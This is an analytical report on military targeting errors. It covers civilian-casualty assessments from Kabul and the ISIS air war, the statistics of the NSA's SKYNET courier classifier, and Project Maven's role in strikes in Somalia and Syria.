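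The survivors fared little better on compensation, although the government had admitted their relatives were civilians. The Pentagon offered payments and help with moving to the United States. By August 2022, 11 of the 144 people promised relocation had reached the country, according to a lawyer for the family quoted in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. In January 2023, Khan reported that none of Ahmadi's surviving relatives had received any money.

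### How the military assesses a casualty claim

Said repeatedly warned against drawing wider conclusions from a "very unique" strike, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argued that his account raised profound questions about the whole drone programme's methods. The best evidence on this dispute is a December 2021 New York Times series on the air war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. The series also explains how the military handles claims that it has killed civilians.

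An assessment starts with an allegation, sometimes from the military itself but more often from a news outlet, a monitoring group or social media. Officers check whether it gives enough detail, such as a specific location and a 48-hour window, then search the strike logs for an attack that fits. If they find one, they can review video and other records. They rate the claim "credible" if it is more likely than not that the strike caused civilian casualties, and "noncredible" if not. A noncredible rating may mean only that officers could not match the claim to a strike.

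Commanders can also order a full investigation, known as an AR 15-6. Airwars, a British monitoring group, describes it as the military's most detailed review of civilian harm. The Kabul strike received a full investigation, but in the campaign against ISIS, reviewers recommended one in fewer than 12 per cent of credible cases.

The official count therefore leaves out deaths for reasons unrelated to whether they happened. More than half of the claims ruled noncredible were rejected because officers found no matching strike in the area, or too many possible ones. The logs were often poor, and one recorded 17 separate attacks in and around Ramadi on a single day as one strike. Officers also dismissed a report of more than 30 deaths because they could not find a Mosul neighbourhood called Siha, which Google Maps lists as "Sihah".

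Even when officers had video, it could mislead them. After a strike in Mosul in January 2017, they watched 82 seconds of footage, saw no civilian casualties and rejected the claim that civilians had died. The strike had killed 16 civilians, which the Pentagon acknowledged in 2020 after years of follow-up by the Times.

Outside monitors lack the military's logs and video and start from local reports, so they can make different mistakes. General Stephen Townsend, who led the campaign in 2016 and 2017, said that outside organisations often did not vet allegations rigorously enough. Some early reports came from ISIS media. But when the Times went to the sites, the larger errors it found were usually undercounts by the military. In the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, the military thought a 2016 strike might have killed between seven and 24 civilians, while the Times documented more than 120 deaths. About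 37 per cent of the claims that the military accepted came from earlier ground investigations by journalists or aid groups, and in those cases its death tolls roughly matched outside reporting. In the cases without such an investigation, the Times found nearly twice as many dead as the military had counted.

### What reporters found in the files

Khan, the series' lead reporter, began requesting the assessments in March 2017. The first concerned Basim Razzo, whose wife, daughter, brother and nephew died in 2015 when American aircraft bombed their Mosul home, mistaking it for a car-bomb factory. The military had watched the house for a total of 95 minutes over several weeks. An analyst saw someone open the gate for a guest and judged this consistent with an ISIS headquarters, an error much like the one in Kabul six years later.

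Central Command then refused to speed up Khan's other requests, and lawyers from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press sued. The Times eventually obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments covering September 2014 to January 2018. The documents ran to more than 5,400 pages, and the military had rated 216 of the cases credible.

Reporters visited the sites of 60 cases in Iraq and Syria that the military had deemed credible and about three dozen others that it had rejected or not yet assessed. Airwars had obtained coordinates for the credible strikes, supposedly accurate to within 100 metres. Khan arrived unannounced, withheld the military's version of events and avoided leading questions, then checked accounts against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records. In 35 of the credible cases, the reporters found the exact impact area and survivors or witnesses.

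In the Pentagon's records, misidentification played a part in only 4 per cent of cases. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths and injuries. Supposed explosives at a bomb factory were probably bags of cotton. The military mistook five men on motorcycles for attackers because their riding "in formation" matched the "signature" of an imminent attack. More often, the military failed to notice civilians at all, which was a factor in 37 per cent of cases at those sites.

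Misidentification was just as common in strikes planned far in advance, so haste does not explain these mistakes very well. Before bombing a suspected chemical-weapons plant in Mosul in March 2016, officers had weeks of surveillance and information from a captured ISIS operative. Their video showed ten children playing nearby, and they classified the children as "transient". An official from the US Agency for International Development objected that the children probably lived there. The officers overruled her, and the strike killed 21 members of an extended family at dinner.

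None of the 1,311 assessments recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, and only one noted a "possible violation" of the rules of engagement. The military made fewer than a dozen condolence payments. Investigators visited a strike site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, replied that enemy territory often made visits impossible and that an honest mistake is not in itself grounds for discipline. His second point is a fair defence of an individual officer, but it does not explain why only a quarter of the files contained any further review, recommendations or lessons, since the military can learn from a mistake without finding anyone guilty.

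In many cases the unit that carried out a strike also assessed it. The problem was most serious with Talon Anvil, a secret special operations team that directed much of the bombing in Syria. Former colleagues told the Times that the team called nearly all its strikes self-defence, which let it avoid most of the usual checks. They also said it turned drone cameras away shortly before impact. Several senior special operations officers denied any widespread pattern of reckless strikes. If the allegation about the cameras is true, even a fully cleared investigator would have had no video of the impact to review.

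### Estimating an error rate

The most important error rate for target nomination is the share of strikes aimed at people or places that were not valid targets. Readers cannot calculate it from the files, because each file starts from an allegation and strikes that drew no allegation are missing. The 216 credible cases are 16 per cent of the released assessments, which is the share of allegations the military accepted. They are less than 1 per cent of the roughly 35,000 strikes in the whole campaign, but that figure leaves out unreported deaths. Neither percentage distinguishes strikes on the wrong target from strikes on a valid target that killed bystanders.

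Misidentified people are especially likely to be missing from the Pentagon's civilian casualty files, because the military may by default count them as enemies killed, as it reportedly did in Operation Haymaker. Former Pentagon adviser Larry Lewis and a colleague wrote in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs that the military should expect to undercount misidentifications systematically when it has few troops on the ground.

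After the Times asked about a 2019 strike on an ISIS camp at Baghuz, Syria, Central Command said the bombs had killed 16 fighters, four civilians and 60 people whose status was unclear. Civilians therefore made up between 5 and 80 per cent of the dead, depending on how many of those 60 were civilians.

The Times's figure of 17 per cent for misidentification is better evidence than the Pentagon's 4 per cent, but it is imprecise. If it refers to the 35 cases in which reporters found witnesses, it represents six incidents. Six out of 35 in a random sample would be compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 33 per cent, and this sample was not random, because the reporters concentrated on Mosul and needed witnesses who had stayed nearby.

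An earlier survey by Khan and another journalist, Anand Gopal, came closer to measuring an error rate because it started from strikes. They examined 103 strike sites in and around Mosul and two towns to the south, and found that one strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the coalition claimed. In about half of those fatal strikes, or roughly ten of the 103, they found no discernible ISIS target nearby. But fighters may have left some sites before the bombs fell, the journalists could not see most of the intelligence, and these were areas of heavy fighting.

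The files show a minimum number of deaths, recurring kinds of mistake and serious failures in the military's reviews. They cannot show how much confirmation bias raises the risk of a wrong strike, because analysts may have reasoned just as badly in strikes that happened to hit the right target. They also cannot give a false positive rate, because that would require a count of the innocent people whom analysts watched and correctly left alone. There is therefore no reliable human error rate for testing the claim that software makes fewer targeting mistakes than people.

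### The 2022 action plan

In August 2022 the Pentagon announced its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which it said drew on lessons from Kabul. As Khan described it, the plan called for a new system to reduce confirmation bias and misidentification, with training on cognitive bias. It also created "civilian harm assessment cells" and promised more ways to help victims beyond condolence payments.

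The plan addressed weaknesses, especially the treatment of each casualty claim as an isolated case. Training was probably its weakest part. Before the 2016 strike on the family in Mosul, a woman correctly questioned the analysts' reading but had no power to stop the attack. The Pentagon was still writing the detailed policy in January 2023, and it later cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians.

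## SKYNET: a classifier for finding couriers in Pakistan

SKYNET was an NSA program that searched Pakistani phone records for people who travelled and used their phones like al-Qaeda's couriers. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two slide presentations about it, and The Intercept (2015) published them. The slides include a false positive rate, which nobody can calculate from the Pentagon's casualty files. Outsiders can use that rate to estimate how many innocent people such a classifier would flag. The slides also show where its examples of couriers came from.

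Couriers mattered because they could lead to al-Qaeda's leaders. The CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan by tracking a courier through phone calling patterns, and American forces killed bin Laden there in 2011.

### Phone records and travel habits

The main account of the experiment is *SKYNET*, a top-secret NSA presentation from June 2012. The agency had a handful of phones that it attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership, and wanted to find others that "behave similarly". It used metadata, which shows who called whom, when, and near which mobile phone mast, but not what the callers said. An older method, call chaining, starts from a suspect's number and follows its contacts outwards. SKYNET's courier search instead covered every phone seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million phones.

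The 55 million were "selectors", the NSA's term for identifiers such as phone numbers. A man with two SIM cards may count twice and a family that shares a phone counts once, so any figure for the number of people flagged is approximate.

The analysts calculated 80 measurements, called features, from each phone's records. These covered travel, such as how many different masts the phone had connected to, and calling habits, such as the average number of incoming calls a day. The couriers' phones moved more than the typical Pakistani phone.

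The second presentation, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists behaviour that analysts found suspicious. The call records came from major Pakistani telecoms companies. Analysts looked for people who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back within a month, especially those who also swapped handsets often, kept switching their phones off, or received calls but made none. Each of these habits has innocent explanations. A cloth trader may visit Lahore every fortnight, and someone short of phone credit may only receive calls.

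### Learning from seven couriers

The analysts first averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by how close it came to that average. At a setting that missed half of the known couriers, this method still flagged 20 per cent of ordinary phones, which would be 11 million across the whole country.

They then tried a random forest, a common machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a label, here "courier" or "not courier". The first question might be whether a phone has used more than 30 masts in a week, and the next whether it makes fewer than two calls a day. A single tree easily picks up coincidences in its training examples, such as one courier often making calls on Tuesdays. A random forest builds each tree from a random selection of the examples and features,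 so these coincidences tend to cancel out. A phone's score is roughly the share of trees that label it "courier". Analysts choose a cut-off and flag every phone that scores above it. If they lower the cut-off, they find more couriers but also flag more innocent people.

The NSA had only seven couriers' phones to use as examples, so the analysts used a leave-one-out test. They set one courier's phone aside, trained the forest to distinguish the other six from random Pakistani phones, and checked how highly it scored the one they had set aside. They repeated this for each of the seven. To measure false alarms, they used 100,000 random phones and assumed that none belonged to a target.

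The forest flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones when the cut-off was set so that it missed half of the couriers. To find more training examples, the analysts then searched Anchory, a collection of NSA reports, for the word "courier" and the code of one NSA office. They took the mobile numbers from those reports and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. With these additions, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent at the same miss rate.

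### What 0.008 per cent means across 55 million phones

At a rate of 0.008 per cent, the forest wrongly flagged one in every 12,500 phones that did not belong to couriers. Almost all of the 55 million phones belonged to people who were not couriers, so if the test results held for the whole country, the first version of the forest would wrongly flag about 99,000 people (0.18 per cent of 55 million), and the improved version about 4,400.

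The precision also depends on how many couriers there were to find. No public source gives that number, so suppose for illustration that there were 1,000. The forest misses half of them and finds 500. In the first version, those 500 are among 99,500 flagged people, so the precision is about 0.5 per cent. In the improved version, they are among 4,900, so the precision is about 10 per cent, and about nine in ten flagged people would still not be couriers.

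The result depends heavily on the assumed number:

| Assumed couriers | Precision at 0.18% false alarms | Precision at 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 53% |

Even if there were 10,000 couriers, which seems far too many for a small hidden leadership, almost half of the people the better version flagged would be innocent. With 1,000 couriers, 90 per cent precision would require a false alarm rate of about one in a million, some 80 times lower than the best rate in the slides.

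McKendrick (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, put the number of wrongly flagged people at about 15,000, but that calculation used Pakistan's whole population instead of the 55 million phones that the program scanned. McKendrick's conclusion that the model was not effective in its own right, but that the phone records had predictive value, also holds with the smaller figure. If there were 1,000 couriers, one in 55,000 phones picked at random would belong to a courier, compared with about one in ten of the phones that the improved forest flagged.

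*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows how a system can flag many innocent people even if it requires many coincidences before flagging anyone. Suppose a system checks 1,000 suspicious attributes, and an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each one. The chance that this person matches 15 particular attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, the chance rises to about 0.02 per cent, because an innocent person already matches five on average. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226. These numbers do not apply to SKYNET, whose forest did not simply count matches, but an analyst impressed by a long list of coincidences could still make the mistake of treating them as if they had been chosen in advance.

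The false alarms would also fall unevenly across the population. A retired clerk who never leaves Karachi has almost no chance of looking like a courier, while a long-distance driver, a travelling salesman or a reporter is much more likely to. Suppose half of the 4,400 false alarms fell on 100,000 long-distance drivers. Their false positive rate would be 2.2 per cent, 275 times the national average. People with unusual travel habits can therefore learn very little about their own risk from the published rate.

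### Who said they were couriers?

Measuring an error rate requires known correct answers, which engineers call labels. SKYNET's labels came from earlier judgments that the agency kept secret. The slides contain no evidence for the judgment that the seven phones belonged to couriers.

The leave-one-out test could not detect errors in the labels. If two of the seven men were really cloth traders, a classifier that correctly ignored them would appear to miss two couriers, and one that flagged them would appear to find two. The test measured agreement with the NSA's earlier judgments, which is the same as accuracy only if those judgments were right. Lavender, which scored people in Gaza, has the same problem, as does any system that learns from an agency's own list of suspects.

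The extra training examples were probably less reliable than the original seven. A report that contains the word "courier" may be about a courier's landlord, or about a suspect who was ruled out as a courier. Choosing numbers for their "interesting" travel was also partly circular, because the classifier was supposed to learn those same habits. Still, the additions sharply cut the false alarms in the test on the seven phones, so many of the new numbers may well have belonged to people with similar habits.

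The analysts also ran the forest on all 55 million phones and checked how many of the highest-scoring ones were already "tasked", meaning under surveillance by the agency. The top 500 included 21 tasked phones, six of them in the top 100. A random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The NSA team took this as a sign that it was "on the right track", and the forest was clearly detecting something that had also interested earlier analysts.

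But a phone under surveillance is not necessarily a courier's phone. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The slides' figure for a random choice implies that about one active phone in 800 was already under surveillance. If that share applied to all 55 million, the NSA was watching some 70,000 phones, far more than any reasonable estimate of the number of al-Qaeda couriers. The other 479 phones in the top 500, which were not under surveillance, may have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to innocent travellers, and the slides report no investigation that would distinguish the two.

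The best-known result concerns Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score was "probably" his. The slide shows his photograph and a number from a terrorism watch list, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera". Zaidan denied belonging to either group. The Intercept inferred from the watch-list number that the government already had a file on him before SKYNET flagged him. The slides do not explain the label, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain it. Zaidan later sued over his suspected place on the kill list.

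Zaidan's score looked like a success to the NSA team because the classifier had picked out a man the government already suspected. If that suspicion was wrong, the score was a false alarm, and what outsiders know about Zaidan suggests that the suspicion was wrong. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had himself interviewed bin Laden, called him "a first class journalist" and pointed out that any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect by the same standard. In an August 2010 letter that American forces took from bin Laden's compound, bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary but not to get involved in how the programme was run. He sounds more like he was dealing with a reporter than instructing a member of his organisation. But the public has not seen the intelligence behind the watch-list entry, so it cannot settle the matter.

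Zaidan's phone may well have behaved like a courier's. His work required him to meet militants, and in 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette of bin Laden's voice. An agency looking for bin Laden had an obvious reason to watch a journalist he trusted, whether or not that journalist belonged to al-Qaeda. Bin Laden himself worried that someone might be monitoring reporters, Zaidan in particular, without their knowledge. A classifier's false alarm rate depends on what its users intend to do with the people it flags. A high score for Zaidan could be useful for surveillance but would be a dangerous mistake for target nomination.

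### Ball's criticism and the reply

The slides drew little technical criticism until early 2016, when the website Ars Technica asked Patrick Ball to examine them. Ball was director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which applies statistics to evidence of abuses. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reported Ball's objection that there were very few "known terrorists" with which to train and test the model. Ball also said that if the NSA had tested the model on the records it used for training, its assessment was "completely bullshit". Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet of* quoted Ball explaining that the usual practice is to hold some data back so that the test includes records not used in training.

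The analysts held back each courier in turn, so Ball's objection about reused records does not apply to the couriers, but it may apply to the random phones. The slides mention 100,000 random phones for both training and testing, without making clear whether these were the same phones. If they were, and the analysts took no other precaution, the forest had already been trained to classify those phones as "not courier", and would flag fewer of them than it would among the same number of new phones. The true false alarm rate would then be higher than 0.008 per cent, perhaps much higher.

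Ball's complaint about the small number of known couriers is harder to answer. Half of seven is three or four phones, and finding four of seven is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent. The lower false alarm rate also rests on very few cases, since 0.008 per cent of 100,000 phones is only eight. Chance could have produced that result if the true rate were half as high or almost twice as high, so the classifier could wrongly flag anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700 people nationwide. However, if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a random sample of 100,000 phones would include about two of them, so one of the eight "false" alarms might have been a real courier.

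One measure in the slides, mean reciprocal rank, worsened from about 1/10 to 1/14 when the analysts added training data. It is the average of one divided by each held-out courier's position in the ranking, so it depends most on couriers at the very top. With seven couriers, a forest would score about 1/14 if it ranked one of them second and the other six thousands of places down. The change probably means little, but a single phone could greatly affect the results.

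The main reply to the critics concerned how SKYNET's output was used. Martin Robbins questioned in the Guardian whether it had influenced targeting decisions at all, and if so, how. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* took up the point and considered it unlikely that the program chose targets by itself, and more likely that it was one source among several for analysts and commanders.

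The slides support this reading. The team judged its results against phones tasked for surveillance, not against a list of people to kill. In the second presentation, the courier model is one input among many, and a "human in the loop" evaluates the travel reports and decides which deserve attention. Killing every suspected courier would also have made little sense, since a dead courier cannot lead anyone to a hidden leader. A list on which one person in ten is a courier would be remarkably good for choosing whom to watch, although the other nine would lose their privacy.

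Human review could also remove many of the errors. Suppose that analysts examine each of the 4,900 people flagged by the improved forest, again assuming 1,000 couriers, and correctly keep 90 per cent of the couriers but wrongly keep 5 per cent of the innocent people. The list would then contain 450 couriers and 220 innocent people. Precision would rise from 10 to 67 per cent, but a third of the people on the list would still be innocent. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers have a different kind of evidence, such as an informant or the content of a call. If they mostly study the same trips and contacts that produced the score, as much of the work in the Intercept slides did, they will tend to mistake the same innocent people for couriers.

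Even a correctly identified courier is not necessarily a lawful target. That depends on the contents of the letters he carries for al-Qaeda's leaders and on his role in the group, and call metadata reveals neither. Just Security warned that reliance on such data could lead officials to treat association alone as grounds for targeting.

No public evidence links a SKYNET score directly to a strike. Some press coverage in 2016 set the false alarm figures beside the number of people killed by drones in Pakistan, but this does not prove a connection. Former NSA director Michael Hayden's remark in May 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata" does not prove one either, because officials could use metadata to locate a man they had already decided to kill, without any classifier having picked him out. The June 2012 presentation described its findings as preliminary, and the public does not know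 whether the NSA later used the courier model routinely, improved it or dropped it. Nextgov asked the NSA how it used and trained SKYNET for the article *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?*, but the agency was not immediately available to comment.

An indirect link is possible and would be very hard to detect. A high score might lead the agency to watch a man's phone. The surveillance might then show him meeting militants, and his target folder might cite those meetings without mentioning the score. An official reading the folder would see what looked like independent evidence. The official would not know that a classifier had selected this man out of 55 million people, or how many others with similar scores had turned out to be harmless.

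## Project Maven in Somalia and Syria

Project Maven is more clearly connected to air strikes than SKYNET, because an American official has said openly that Maven helped identify targets for them. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and has since expanded it into software that staff use from first detection to the order to attack. A November 2026 investigation compared civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven was introduced there. The comparison shows little about the software's effect, mainly because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

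### From drone video to Maven Smart System

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's developers trained computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, to scan the footage before analysts reviewed it. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor.

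The Washington think tank CSIS, in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, uses "Maven" for the whole programme, including the detection models, and "Maven Smart System" for Palantir's platform, which displays the models' detections on a map with other intelligence. At Central Command in 2024, the platform drew on 179 data sources.

Suppose a drone films a truck beside a farm building. A detection model, trained on thousands of labelled pictures to recognise trucks from above, draws a yellow box around this one on an analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or corrects the label. The platform can also show other information about the location, such as radar tracks, intercepted signals or an entry in a military database. If the analyst concludes that the truck is carrying rockets, he can nominate it as a target. An algorithm then ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by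 time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same system.

Large language models, added later, can search thousands of detections for patterns over time and suggest courses of action. The platform used Anthropic's Claude early in the 2026 war with Iran. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as more of an interface to the platform's other parts than a source of target recommendations. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets.

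Staff previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. This was slow, but some of the handovers probably gave another person a chance to notice a mistake in the target. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reported that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of the older systems. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, with a permanent place in the Pentagon's budget.

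### Accuracy in good and bad conditions

The best-known accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, which *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* relayed. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly.

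More figures appeared in 2026 in *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, but they describe older models. The first generation scored below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 per cent. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, notes that some models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. CSIS reports that the platform has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figure, so these numbers are a poor guide to the software in use today.

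A single percentage also does not show what kind of mistake the model makes. If the model finds six of ten trucks on a road, it scores 60 per cent by one measure. If it draws ten boxes and four of them surround rocks, it scores 60 per cent by another measure, precision. Precision matters more for nomination because a wrong box can start staff working on a target that does not exist. But a missed object can also lead to deaths if it is a family's car next to the target.

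Human checking removes some of the wrong boxes. If 60 of every 100 boxes are right and analysts judge 84 per cent of all boxes correctly, they would keep about 50 correct detections and six wrong ones, a precision of 89 per cent. If only 30 of the 100 boxes are right, the same analysts would keep 25 correct detections and 11 wrong ones, so nearly a third of what they passed on would be wrong, and automation bias would raise that share.

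### Evidence for speed

The military has better data on speed. The 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which Georgetown University's CSET studied in *Building the Tech Coalition*. In the 2023 and 2024 exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards.

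These figures measure output, and a fast cell can still choose the wrong targets. CSIS argues that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", since it saves time that analysts used to spend gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Maven, said that gathering data had taken 97 per cent of people's time and left 3 per cent for analysis. If that was true of the 2003 cell, its 2,000 staff did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people would have at most a third of that time for the same number of targets, so each target would get less analysis unless the software did some of it. Cukor's percentages were surely rough and the calculation is only illustrative, but it suggests that some of the gain in speed may come from less human scrutiny. Manson also warned that people's ability to cross-check targets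 was quietly eroding.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". This is plausible, because reporters who visited strike sites in Iraq and Syria found that the military more often failed to notice civilians than mistook them for fighters. Software that scans every frame might spot people a tired analyst would miss. Testing the claim would require comparing strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not.

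### Somalia before and after December 2017

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, attempts the nearest available comparison. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The date of Maven's arrival comes from Manson's book, which reports that the software reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase with American special forces, in December 2017. The casualty figures come from Airwars' records of alleged American strikes and the civilian harm that followed them.

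Somalia was an important early test for Maven. Maven's developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

The investigation compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The last row is calculated from them.

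| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Shabibi concluded that there was no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The investigation did not attribute the extra deaths to the software. It listed other possible causes and said that secrecy made it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases.

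### Other explanations for the rise

The increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians if each strike had remained as deadly as before. The higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets. But the Trump administration had also made strikes in Somalia easier to approve.

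It is unclear whether a typical strike became more dangerous to civilians. Based on the published fractions, about nine of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, as did at least 31 of the 153 later ones. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four.

The looser strike rules are the most obvious rival explanation for the pattern in the table, because they could easily produce both more strikes and a larger share that harmed civilians. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

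These rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period combines about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. Separating those nine months would show whether strikes and deaths had already jumped by the autumn of 2017, in which case Maven could not have caused that jump.

Better reporting might also explain part of the rise. Airwars first released its Somalia data in February 2020, after both periods had ended, so it probably did not start searching more thoroughly partway through. But by then, local reports from 2016 may have been harder to find than reports from 2019.

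The totals also depend on which allegations count. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 if it includes only cases that the American military confirmed or whose reporting Airwars graded as fair. If it includes all allegations, the range is 244 to 407. The minimums for the investigation's two periods add up to 104, more than the minimum of 91 for the entire campaign. The investigation therefore probably included some weaker allegations, unless Airwars has revised its grades since. If weak allegations were more common in one period, they would distort the comparison.

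The American military's count of civilian deaths would be a poor substitute. According to Airwars, the military had confirmed only five civilian deaths in Somalia. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document showing that Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, tracked 14 allegations in 2018 and found two credible. The command may also have counted all military-aged men it killed as combatants.

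Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 153 later strikes used Maven. Suppose it assisted 15 of them, and one in five would have harmed civilians without it. If Maven halved that risk, it would have prevented one or two harmful strikes, far too few to notice in the totals. If it doubled the risk, it would have added three, which would be almost as hard to detect.

Shabibi's conclusion is therefore correct as worded, but the figures do not show that Maven increased harm either. The Pentagon makes the claims for Maven and holds the strike records, so it is fair to expect it to settle the question. But it has been publishing less about Somalia. DeCamp (2026) reported in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes there in 2026 by early December, but had stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

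### The van at Barisha

Shabibi's investigation also describes a strike in Syria that reportedly involved Maven. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special operations forces raided the hideout of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. According to the investigation, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi credits Manson's book with revealing Maven's role in the raid.

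The vehicle was a van carrying three men. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, said they were farm labourers on their way home from work at an olive press. The strike killed his two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm.

NPR (2021) sued the Pentagon for records of the strike and eventually obtained a redacted copy of the Pentagon's 2020 assessment. *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the assessment in detail. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where American forces had just fought. It turned towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on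 an unlit road. The van kept moving and the aircraft hit it, then fired again at the men as they fled.

The Pentagon concluded that the men were a threat because they had not heeded the warnings. Its other evidence was weak. A defence official had initially said that the van fired on American helicopters, but an official later wrote in an email that no one had fired from it. A pilot took secondary explosions as a sign of weapons on board, but the Pentagon could not establish what had exploded. An analyst recommended writing a top-secret annex to explain why the dead men counted as combatants, if the intelligence supported that. Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it.

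The military rejected the claim of civilian harm without contacting Barakat. According to Just Security's *A New Standard for Evidence of Civilian Harm*, it objected in part that photographs from NPR and Airwars lacked metadata, which it had apparently never demanded before. After further questions from NPR in 2023, the Pentagon agreed to consider a request to reopen the case. Shabibi reports that it never released the results of this second review.

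If the account of Maven's role is right, the software correctly detected a van on the road, and an accuracy test would count the detection as a success. People made the fatal judgment that the van was hostile, within about a minute. Maven may still have contributed to the deaths by drawing the commander's attention to a vehicle in the middle of a raid, when there was almost no time to find out who was inside.

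The evidence for Maven's role is weaker than the evidence for the strike itself. According to NPR's description of the Pentagon assessment, which does not mention software, troops observed the van. This is compatible with Manson's account, since an alert could have led the troops to look. But the public case for Maven's involvement depends on Manson's book alone. A reviewer for Lawfare found it hard to understand how Manson had gathered so much information about the programme.

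### What victims can learn about the software

Barakat had no public account of Maven's role in the strike until 2026, almost seven years later. Nothing NPR reported from the 2020 assessment would have prompted his lawyers to ask for a record of the detection. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon inquiry into an April 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. The inquiry found that the team had followed standard procedures. The strike came four months after Maven's reported arrival, but it is not publicly known whether the software had any part in it.

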